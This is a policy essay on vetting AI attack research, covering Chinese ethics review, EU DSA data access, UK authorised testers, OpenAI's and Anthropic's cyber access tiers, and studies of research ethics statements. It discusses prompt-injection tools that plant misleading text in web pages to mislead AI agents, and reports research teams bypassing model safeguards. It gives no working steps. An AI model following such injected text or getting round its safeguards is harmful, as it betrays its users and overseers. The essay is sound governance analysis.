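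In August 2025, MIIT and other departments published a draft for comment, then titled *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). Article 12 of the draft required applicants to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology. The final text drops misuse and abuse from the clause and covers only the risks of the technology's expected application. It also adds a duty to describe monitoring and early-warning measures.

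This may make little practical difference for most AI products, but for attack research it removes the most important part of the assessment, because the expected application of a red-teaming tool is red-teaming. A team could honestly report that authorised testers will use its tool to make AI agents safer and, on a literal reading, complete the assessment without mentioning thieves.

A careful committee could still raise the possibility of misuse, because it has to weigh the project's risks against its benefits, and that clause isn't limited to expected uses. The older rules also require applicants to describe possible ethical risks in general. But a committee that has to think of the misuse itself is in a weaker position than one that has the applicant's written assessment. In its explanation, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's Department of Science and Technology (工业和信息化部科技司)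 gave no reason for the change.

### Does attack research count?

Article 2 covers AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. It doesn't mention security research.

A broad reading would cover a lot of attack research. Tools that could disrupt many AI agents at once might threaten public order, and attacks on medical or driving systems could endanger lives. Chongqing's science bureau (重庆市科学技术局) has read the scope very broadly. Its guidance, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), lists activities involving the management, development, supply and use of AI among those that need ethics review. However, the bureau wrote it under the 2023 rules, and it applies only in Chongqing.

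The narrow reading relies on officials' stated concerns. 工业和信息化部科技司 gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of the risks that made the Measures necessary, and does not mention attack research. The headings in Article 15 also suit products better than attacks. A committee can sensibly ask whether a recruitment system is fair or whether its users can override it, but it's much harder to say what fairness would mean for a program that plants misleading text in a web page. The controllability heading even covers whether a model can withstand interference, which attack researchers help developers find out.

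Under the 2023 rules, researchers first assess their own project with guidance from the committee, and apply for a review only if they find that it falls within the scope. Someone who sees no risk to public order will not apply, and the committee may never learn of the project. Researchers often miss such risks, as the Stanford review showed. Cautious teams at large universities will probably go through the review, while other teams doing similar work won't.

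### The 2026 pilots

In May 2026 MIIT announced a trial of the system. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the trial would start in provinces that already host national AI pilot zones, and its tasks included setting up committees and exploring how to build service centres. Xinhua cited algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the risks behind the trial.

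SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, a European summary of the ministry's notice, describes a pilot that ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026. Each province nominated one or two cities, and provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews. The programme also aimed to produce more than five technical standards and a database of risk cases. The cities had to submit summary reports at the end, and the best performers could expect publicity and preferential funding, so the cities had some reason to describe their results favourably.

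*工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (姜, 2026) reports from a government press conference that on 26 August the ministry was organising ethics reviews in several cities. No results are known to have appeared by early December, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many projects the committees refused or whether any committee has considered an attack tool. Officials at the press conference also promised to build up a database of security flaws in AI products. They will need attack researchers to fill it, and those researchers may have to go through the ethics review first.

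### Data from Europe's largest platforms

The European Union uses the questions differently, to decide who may see private data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, lets researchers obtain data from designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Access previously depended on what companies chose to offer, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The regulator is one of the national authorities, called Digital Services Coordinators, that assess the applications.

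To become a "vetted researcher" for a particular project, an applicant must meet every condition in Article 40(8):

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent from commercial interests
- disclose the funding of the research
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate
- carry out the research for the purposes that the law allows
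- promise to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

The only permitted purposes are to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections and public health, and to assess what the companies do about them.

Article 40 is clearer than the Chinese rules because it spells out the consequences of a researcher's answers. A researcher whose purpose falls outside the list gets no data. A coordinator can also end the access of someone who no longer meets the conditions, so a researcher who takes new funding partway through a project could lose access. Being refused is much less serious than in China, however, because the researcher loses only the data and may continue by other means.

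The test for funders is narrow. Commercial interests can disqualify an applicant, but Article 40 contains no rule against money from a defence ministry or a foreign government. It also leaves "independent from commercial interests" undefined, so a coordinator must decide whether a university team with one company grant is independent enough. The condition is meant to protect the public from biased research, not to catch funders who plan to misuse the findings, and it probably wouldn't catch one whose grant looked honest.

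Another clause matters more for security researchers. A platform has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change a data request if granting it would seriously weaken the security of its service or expose confidential information, and it must propose an alternative. The clause is reasonable, but a platform could have the strongest grounds for withholding the data that would show a weakness.

Researchers can take a second route if they only need public data, such as posts they can search through an interface. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that they apply directly to the platform. This route is open to people at non-profit organisations as well as universities, but they too must disclose their funding and be independent from commercial interests. Researchers investigating a platform may therefore have to tell it who is funding their work. Anyone whose funder wants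 to stay anonymous, or fears retaliation, would hesitate to apply.

The European Commission sets out the detailed procedure in a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers in the main law. According to the Commission, the act builds on earlier voluntary schemes and is meant to make practice consistent between countries. Researchers submit their requests through a central website, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page from the Croatian regulator HAKOM.

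Coordinators began assessing applications on 29 October 2025, according to a statement from Medienrat (2025), the media regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community. The process was still at an early stage almost seven months later, on 19 May 2026, when officials met the platforms to help launch the first data requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). It is too soon to know how often coordinators turn researchers down over their funding, or how they interpret commercial independence.

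### Britain's authorised testers

British law makes it a crime to create indecent images of children, including realistic ones made by computer. A tester who asks an AI model for such an image to check its safeguards may commit this offence if the safeguards fail, because a good purpose doesn't by itself make the image legal.

In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. It would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organisations as authorised testers. The government's example was the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child abuse imagery and gets it removed. The testers could also check for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. A group of experts would help design safeguards for the testing.

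Even if the amendment becomes law, it will protect only the organisations that ministers designate. It is uncertain whether any authorised tester was working by the end of 2026, so the scheme counts as a proposal for now.

It is a kind of purpose-based oversight, since the same act would be lawful for an authorised tester and criminal for anyone else. But the government mainly considers who the organisation is, and the announcement contained no duty to name funders. A commercial interest would not disqualify a tester. AI developers were among the first candidates despite their commercial interest in their own models, which would count against them under Article 40.

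That is easier to defend for this kind of material than for attack research in general. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make these images, so a short list of testers excludes few useful researchers. But thousands of people have legitimate reasons to look for flaws in AI agents, too many for a minister to sensibly designate one by one.

### The invented project under each law

Suppose the university team of four were in China. Its leader would first have to decide whether a tool that misleads office agents threatens public order. If the leader decided it didn't, the team could start work right away. Otherwise, the team would write that its purpose was to help developers repair failures, and the committee would probably approve of that purpose.

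The funding entry would be harder, because none of the three funders has replied. The team could write "none yet" and arguably comply. If the defence contractor offered money after the committee approved the project, the leader would have to report the offer only if it changed the ethical risk, which a new funder doesn't necessarily do. An agreement to give the contractor the log of successful attacks six months early would be a stronger reason to report. If the leader didn't report it, the committee might not find out until the next follow-up, when the tool could already be finished.

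Article 40 would not apply to the project as it stands, because the team wants to test a model, and the company that makes it may not run a very large platform. The team could add a study of how often people hide instructions for AI agents in social media posts, and request data for that study. The team would then have to connect those hidden instructions to a systemic risk in the EU, perhaps to consumers or public security, and building a better attack tool would not qualify as a purpose for the request.

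The AI company's offer would now count against the team, because the grant might compromise its independence from commercial interests and the company's veto over publication would conflict with the promise to publish. The contractor's six months of exclusive access might be allowed if the team still published within a reasonable time. A research council grant would cause no difficulty. The coordinator would therefore object most to the AI company, which has a commercial reason to hide failures, and might object little to the contractor, which could use the attacks.

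The British scheme would matter only if the agents could generate images and the team wanted to test whether hidden text could make them produce illegal ones. The government's announcement mentioned developers and child-protection groups but not universities, so the team would probably need an authorised tester to run that test. Without one, the team should leave the test out, however good its reasons, and the company would have to find out for itself whether the attack works.

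## How do AI companies vet security researchers?

AI companies already vet researchers by purpose when they decide who may use their models for hacking. Their ordinary models block many requests about breaking into computers, even from professionals who have the owner's permission. Since early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have lifted some of those blocks for people who prove their identity and describe their work. Neither company lists a question about funding among its requirements, though both take some interest in who the work is for.

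The programmes are mainly for people who use AI to test ordinary software and networks, which is only part of AI security research. A researcher who wants a model's help to build an attack agent would probably need to join one. But someone who tries to make the model itself break its rules is testing the company's own product, so the company is in an awkward position when it judges their application.

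### Why give some users more than others?

These programmes are based on an idea called differential access, whose supporters want developers to give defenders better AI tools than attackers can get. Refusing everyone doesn't achieve that, because attackers can use freely available models slightly behind the best ones or steal a better model, and a hostile state can build its own. Defenders who respect the restrictions would then be worse equipped than their opponents.

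Judging each request by its wording doesn't work well. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". That person may want to repair the code or break into somebody else's system.

In a detailed version of the argument from 2025, the developer first measures what the model can do and how much of that would help attackers. If the capabilities are modest, the developer opens them to everyone and encourages defenders to use them. Riskier capabilities go to vetted users, whose permissions may differ. A model that could give ordinary people the offensive power of a state would go to very few users. Its operator might run attack tests on behalf of other organisations without giving them access to the model.

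The developer also has to choose users, considering how safely they can handle the tool and how many other people their work protects. A firm that maintains widely used software could meet both criteria. A small hospital is important but may have nobody who can use an attack tool safely, so it might do better to hire a security firm that has access. The developer then verifies users' identities, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules, and monitors what they do.

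A good purpose is not enough to qualify an applicant under this scheme. Someone with a weak password is a bad candidate whatever their motives, because a thief could take over the account. Supporters accept that tight controls are complicated to run and shut out people who would have used the tools well.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who wanted even more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety*, the company wanted very few users to need to join.

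The programme has grown with almost every new model since. In May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In August it reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Days earlier it had delayed the release of its next major model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reports that many defenders had been getting frequent refusals from the leading companies' models.

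Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and includes models that OpenAI has trained specially for hacking. Red users can ask for working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

Researchers who need working attacks gain almost nothing from Blue and much more from Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test with advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model of the time, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals security researchers had complained about, completed 57.3%. OpenAI chose requests that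 Blue isn't meant to handle, so the test is a poor measure of Blue's value for ordinary defence.

Red has become more important since August. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported on 1 September that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. Blue users currently face the standard restrictions on Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, though OpenAI says it is working on extending the looser settings for Astra to them. Even organisations that already have Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

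### From Glasswing to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic began by choosing the users itself, giving Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to a group of technology and cybersecurity companies in April 2026. No other AI company had released a new model this way at the time, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic called the effort Project Glasswing and described it in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) as an urgent attempt to use the model for defence.

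Other researchers could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level of access and loosened the restrictions on Anthropic's less powerful models. The application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, invited people to apply if the filters blocked work they believed was legitimate.

Some requests stayed off limits no matter who made them. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separated dual-use work from activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Applicants could not use the form to unblock the latter. So purpose mattered only for moderately dangerous requests, much as Grinbaum and Adomaitis's threshold would imply.

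In October Anthropic replaced the single level with three:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access adds authorised break-ins, exploit development and the building of attack tools. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application in collaboration with the US government.

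The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes Mythos 5.2 in every tier, with restrictions that vary by tier. In about six months, access to Mythos models expanded from a handpicked group of companies to individuals with a paid account and an approved application. Glasswing organisations, the early members, were to move into Specialized Access without needing a new approval for the models available at the time.

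### What the forms ask

The companies publish most of their requirements. OpenAI does so on its help pages and in *Request Daybreak Access*, its form for organisations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government-issued ID; individuals also need a hardware security key | Government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie |
| Employer | Basic business details and security capabilities | Legal name, address and registration number |
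| Purpose | The defensive work that the applicant wants to do | What the team does and how it will use Claude |
| Authorisation | Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test | In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance |
| Funding | Not listed | Not listed |
| Government links | Whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one | More caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers |

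Anthropic checks who applicants are and what they have done more than why they want access. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has professional accreditation or has recently been publicly credited with discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence such as a redacted report from a recent job. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It can verify all of these things, but mostly has to trust what a team says about how it will use Claude.

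According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), Anthropic's filters blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved them within three hours. The newsletter suggests that approval depends on public work under a specific organisation's name, such as conference talks or published flaws. That is a guess from early cases, but it fits the published requirements.

OpenAI's terms require an organisation to warrant that everything on its application form is correct and to report material changes. OpenAI treats a misleading answer or a failure to report a change as a material breach of contract. It can suspend access without a refund. If users break the programme's terms and someone else sues OpenAI as a result, the organisation has to cover the costs, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply.

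### Customers instead of funders

Anthropic comes closest to asking about funders when it considers who the work is ultimately for. It explained in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that organisations which primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers are more likely to pass its tools on or use them for something else. It also considers whether an organisation's main business is defence against attacks, and whether somebody could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to give access. The concern about compelled access is sensible, because the FBI obtained a university's findings by subpoena in the Tor case.

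OpenAI treats government work differently. It has a separate programme for lawful defensive work that supports an approved government mission or protected infrastructure. Contractors can use it for such work, but the terms forbid offensive operations. A defence contractor might therefore face extra suspicion at one company and have a dedicated programme at OpenAI.

If the invented university team took the defence contractor's money, Anthropic's caution wouldn't apply to the team, because it concerns organisations that primarily serve military customers. The team could describe its work accurately to Anthropic without mentioning the contractor. For OpenAI, the team would have to decide whether a private contractor's grant counts as work on behalf of a government, which probably depends on what the contractor is doing for the government. If the money came instead from the AI company whose model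 the team was testing, the team could complete both forms without disclosing it.

AI companies have practical reasons not to ask about funding. A company that wants to prevent misuse learns more from a researcher's identity and security than from a list of grants. It also doesn't publish the research, so it isn't responsible for any bias that funding introduces. But neither company is known to have explained why it doesn't ask about funding.

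### What happens after approval

Anthropic requires everyone in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although organisations that already have an exemption for certain models can avoid this for internal work. OpenAI also monitors use, and approval for Daybreak doesn't exempt anyone from data retention. Both policies make it easier to catch someone who lied on the form, but an AI company may end up holding records of unrepaired flaws that researchers have found in other companies' software. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control, which would help large customers more than individuals.

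Approval is limited to a particular user and a particular use. A security firm with access to Claude for its own systems must apply again before using it for clients. OpenAI likewise restricts Daybreak to internal work, and sends firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. These limits control who else benefits from the access, so they come closer to the question about results than anything on the forms. Judging by their published requirements, neither company asks researchers when or where they will publish.

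An approved user can challenge a mistaken block. In an email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic directs customers to a form for reporting false positives, and a team then reviews the reported block. OpenAI tells users to contact support if they think a filter has blocked a clearly defensive request.

Rejected applicants have fewer options. Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. OpenAI may let them try verification again, but says that if the account remains ineligible, its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. China's ethics committees, by contrast, must explain a refusal, though they hear appeals against their own decisions.

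### The August revocations

In August 2026 several people lost access to Daybreak Blue. One wrote in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that the access had worked for more than a month and then vanished without an email or warning. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a technical issue had affected a limited number of users and told this user to apply again. The new application failed with a message that the user's identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible. Support then said it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

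Two more people in the same discussion described similar problems. One, who posted on 19 August, had been using the model the day before. The other exchanged more than 20 messages with OpenAI's AI support system and turned on extra security measures at its suggestion, but OpenAI could neither change nor explain the person's status.

OpenAI has since apologised. It says on its help page that it corrected a problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts, and adds, "This was our error". It invited those users to reapply under the current requirements but did not guarantee approval. The wording suggests that the original checks may have been at fault. If so, OpenAI may have approved some people it would otherwise have refused, and withdrawing their access would be easier to defend than it first appeared.

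These reports come from the users themselves and cover only a few people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many accounts lost access or how many got it back. But OpenAI's statement confirms the main facts, which show that one weakness of private vetting is that a company can remove a researcher's main tool in the middle of a project, and the researcher may never find out which requirement they failed to meet. Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI was punishing anyone for their research.

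### Large firms and everyone else

Independent researchers can apply to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes, but not for the tiers that matter most for attack research. OpenAI's August announcement described Blue and Red as available to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access. One example scheme in the 2025 version of the differential-access argument would have allowed more, giving large numbers of independent researchers managed access to exploit generation.

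Anthropic accepts universities as organisations, but its evidence rules for Red Team Access describe in-house security teams, testing firms and government teams, none of which fits a university research group very well. The invented team might apply as an in-house red team and offer its publications as evidence, but it would also need proof of the university's security programme. It could apply for Defense Access instead, but that doesn't cover building attack tools.

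Whether people can get verified also depends on the platform through which they use a model. Cursor, a coding tool that offers Claude, told a user in the forum thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program* that verification was available to Enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans. In *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security applications complained that the filters had made Cursor with Claude Opus 4.8 almost unusable. The developer tried Anthropic's form, was referred back to Cursor, and found no way to apply there. Anthropic's current rules do let people apply through platforms that support the programme.

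Large firms were prominent from the start. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 participating organisations. Eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the others were established technology and security companies. The partners listed in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) include Accenture, IBM, KPMG and PwC. They can use the models in work for their clients, but the clients don't get direct access. A small testing firm may therefore have to compete for customers against partners with a much better tool.

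AI companies can cite real differences in risk between organisations and lone researchers. Anthropic requires organisations with Red Team Access to confirm that they carry out background checks, control their employees' devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. A background check offers little assurance if a lone researcher runs it on themselves. An organisation also has more to lose if it breaks a contract.

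OpenAI denies favouring anyone. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). At that point only vetted vendors, organisations and researchers could use its more permissive model, and OpenAI promised to expand access. It has also committed $10 million in credits to security teams, and the first recipients include specialist firms such as Trail of Bits. Anthropic says it wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can", and it aims to decide Defense Access applications within two days. These replies are fair about everyday defence, but they don't give independent researchers a route to the attack tiers.

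### When the company is the target

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security researcher Helton compares Anthropic's programme to a bank's customer checks. A bank confirms who the customer is, learns what normal activity looks like and examines riskier customers more closely. The comparison works well for someone who uses Claude to test a client's network, but less well for someone looking for faults in Claude, because a bank's customers aren't usually trying to show that the bank is unsafe.

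The conflict of interest predates these programmes. Goldman, in *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, reported on a paper in which 23 researchers, academics and creative workers complained that the terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others often prohibited research into their models' vulnerabilities. They called for legal and technical protection for good-faith testers.

Vetting gives the companies another kind of power over their critics. Daybreak users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Read literally, this means a researcher needs OpenAI's permission to test OpenAI's own systems with Daybreak. The terms also let OpenAI suspend an organisation's access at its sole discretion to protect its services "or its business". Anthropic reserves a narrower right to withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies, but it too decides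 whether a violation has occurred.

Such a power can affect research even if the company never abuses it. A team whose next project depends on Red access might leave an embarrassing result out of a paper without anyone asking it to. This self-censorship would be hard to detect from outside.

Both companies involve governments to some extent. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Government testers are harder to intimidate than a university team because their careers don't depend on one company's goodwill. Anthropic consults the US government about Specialized Access, but its rules for the two lower tiers mention no outside reviewer.

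A researcher turned down by either company can still use its ordinary models. Those are the right models for many studies of how chatbots fail, since most of the public uses them. But the researcher can't test the less restricted versions, where a failure could do more damage.

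## Can a stated purpose be trusted?

An honest researcher may give a reviewer a purpose statement that is true but barely informative, and a dishonest one may give a false statement that the reviewer believes. The evidence about honest researchers comes from studies of what they write about risk in their papers. Nobody is known to have tested reviewers of AI attack research with false applications, so the evidence about dishonest applicants comes mostly from firms that sell DNA and firms that set up companies.

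Both sets of evidence give little reason to trust a stated purpose. Honest researchers tend to claim the same benefits, and checkers often accept false accounts. Statements of fact, such as who will receive the results, are more useful than statements of purpose, mainly because somebody can later prove them false.

### What honest researchers write

In the most relevant study, *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each presented and tested an AI agent that breaks into computers on its own. They found 35 through Scopus, a database of academic publications, and 19 among preprints that cite two early papers in the field. They scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether its researchers had discussed misuse, protected their lab or reported flaws to the companies affected. Happe did the first scoring, two AI models repeated it, and Happe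 and Cito settled the disagreements.

In every paper, the researchers named somebody who would benefit. In 72% of the papers, they said there were too few human testers or that their agent would make security testing available to more people. In another 15%, they said they were preparing defenders. These benefits may be real, but they don't help a reviewer tell one project from another when most teams claim the same thing.

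In 57% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that someone could misuse the agent. Only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, which Happe and Cito defined as reporting a flaw or a bypassed safeguard to the company responsible, restricting access to the agent, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Including general advice, such as hardening a network, raises the share to about a third.

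Reviewers can learn something from whether a team acknowledges misuse. Of the teams that did, 52% gave defenders at least general advice or took a concrete step, compared with 9% of the others. For concrete steps alone, the figures were 23% and 4%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small.

A reviewer who expected teams that acknowledged possible misuse to keep their agents private would often have been wrong. Researchers released the code or the attack prompts for half of the papers. They acknowledged possible misuse in 70% of those papers, compared with 44% of the rest.

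The researchers were much more careful about their own labs. In 91% of the papers, they described at least one measure to contain the agent during tests, such as running it in a sealed environment or having a human approve its commands. These measures don't protect anyone from a stranger who downloads the agent and removes them. Nine teams got around an AI model's safeguards, and none reported telling the company that made the model. Only two teams wrote that better models would make their agents easier to abuse.

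Happe and Cito could judge only what the papers reported, and some teams may have done more. In 43% of the papers, the researchers didn't say whether they would release their code. Happe and Cito therefore counted generously, assuming that all of those teams were withholding their code for safety and accepting general advice as a countermeasure. Even then, 30% of the papers had no countermeasure.

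Researchers who attack language models often don't mention misuse in their papers. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 41 and a mention of misuse in 37%. No researchers reported warning a company about a weakness before publishing, but many had attacked old models or models they had trained themselves, so a warning would have achieved little.

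The researchers also disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Some who had built defences wrote that nobody could misuse them, while another team warned that attackers could study its defence to evade it. All of them may have been sincere. A reviewer who read only the statements would have thought the project with the warning was more dangerous, though that team may just have thought harder about the risks.

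Lent and colleagues found a related problem in Kaffee and colleagues' checklist. The checklist includes questions about harmful uses, and in language-model security the answer will typically be "yes". A question that almost everyone answers the same way cannot help a reviewer decide which projects to examine.

Security research in general shows a similar pattern. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839, though most of these were theoretical or proposed better designs and detection methods. They also interviewed 24 researchers, many of whom had reviewed papers. One said, "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically", and added that a reviewer can only judge whether the write-up addresses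 the issues.

The same interviews give some reasons to think better of researchers than their papers suggest. Several had dropped ideas early because they couldn't find an ethical way to pursue them, and a count of published papers misses those projects. But one interviewee had seen researchers tell an ethics board as little as possible to get an easy approval. People who volunteer for interviews about ethics probably care about it more than the average researcher, so the interviews may make the field look better than it is.

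### What happens when statements are compulsory

Most of the researchers in these studies didn't have to write about ethics. Conferences have since found out what happens when they do.

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words and used more positive words than negative ones. About 10% of teams in effect declined, for example by writing "not applicable". Some took the task seriously, and the longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on its text generator GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) cites a small survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. The respondents saw the statement as a burden, and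 the majority spent less than two hours on it.

The statements by researchers who study attacks on AI and defences against them were no better. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) covers 88 such statements. In 58, the researchers mainly repeated their conclusions or plans for future work, and in 43 they named no negative effect. They raised a security risk in only 23, even though security was the subject of their research.

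NeurIPS did catch some problems. The organisers sent ethics advisers 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had been flagged by reviewers for ethical concerns. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised the broader impact statement or removed problematic data. These reviewers could read the whole paper, which someone assessing a purpose statement before the research begins could not do. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021.

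The main security conferences now have ethics rules of their own. Happe and Cito compared what six of them asked for in 2026:

| Topic | Required | Encouraged, or required in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P | CCS, NDSS |
| Who could be affected | USENIX Security | CCS |
| Benefits and harms | USENIX Security, EuroS&P, NDSS | IEEE S&P, CCS |
| Steps to reduce harm | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P, CCS, NDSS |
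| Possible misuse | None | USENIX Security, CCS |
| Review by an ethics board | None | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS, NDSS |
| Reporting flaws to those affected | None | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS, NDSS |

The sixth conference, AsiaCCS, gives authors only a sentence or two of guidance. All six can reject a paper that fails to comply.

Happe and Cito doubt that these rules will do much to reduce misuse, because researchers can satisfy most of them by discussing harm without preventing any. USENIX Security is a partial exception, because it requires authors to at least list any harm they offer no way to reduce. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask what concrete steps prevent misuse and what harm remains, which is close to the question about results.

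USENIX Security found it easier to enforce the presence of an ethics section than its quality. When it made the section compulsory for 2025, it rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing, according to Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. Several of the 20 researchers they interviewed warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, with people asking an AI model to write the section.

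USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) strongly encourages an ethics appendix for the 2027 conference but no longer requires one. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper. The organisers expect most papers to need little analysis and want to save the effort for research with new or substantial risks. They didn't say that the compulsory statements had failed.

### Buyers with false stories

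Dishonest applicants are harder to study because the successful ones are not detected. Researchers in two other fields avoided this problem by posing as suspicious customers and counting how many firms would serve them.

Esvelt (2024) described a test of DNA suppliers to a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. With the FBI's approval, his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. The buyer used a false name, had no connection with influenza research, and claimed to work for an organisation that doesn't do laboratory experiments. Thirty-six of the companies shipped the DNA. They broke no law, because none required them to screen orders.

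Only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to the website Genetic Literacy Project (2024). Membership in the industry's trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, made little difference, as 12 of the 13 members tested shipped.

The trade group disputes what this shows. It said the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the DNA and the customer correctly, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. If so, some sellers trusted a real and reputable institution, and the test is weaker evidence of how they would treat a stranger. It would still show that a respected name can make up for an implausible story, which matters if a regulator plans to rely on affiliations.

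The test also combined two safeguards. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that sellers can check whether a DNA sequence is dangerous and, separately, whether the customer is legitimate. A seller that failed to recognise the sequence had little reason to question the buyer, so some of the 36 companies that shipped may not have examined the false account at all. The results describe screening in October 2023, and some companies may have improved since.

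Esvelt said in the sellers' defence that they don't want to supply harmful DNA to anyone unauthorised, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. Reviewers of AI attack research would have the same difficulty, since there is no official list of legitimate attack researchers.

The larger test concerned shell companies, which have no real business and which criminals can use to hide money. International rules require the firms that set up these companies to identify the real owner. In *Global Shell Games*, Sharman (2014) describes how he and two colleagues sent enquiries from 21 invented consultants, asking what identity documents the firms would need. Some profiles suggested an ordinary customer, and others a corrupt official, a money launderer or someone financing terrorism.

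*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which researchers sent 7,146 enquiries to almost 3,800 firms in 2010 and 2011. About 60% of the enquiries received no reply, and 22% of the replies asked for no identification. The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 enquiries, and the share of all enquiries that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%. That rise is too small to mean much, especially as the list of firms had changed, but a decade of stricter rules had produced no visible improvement.

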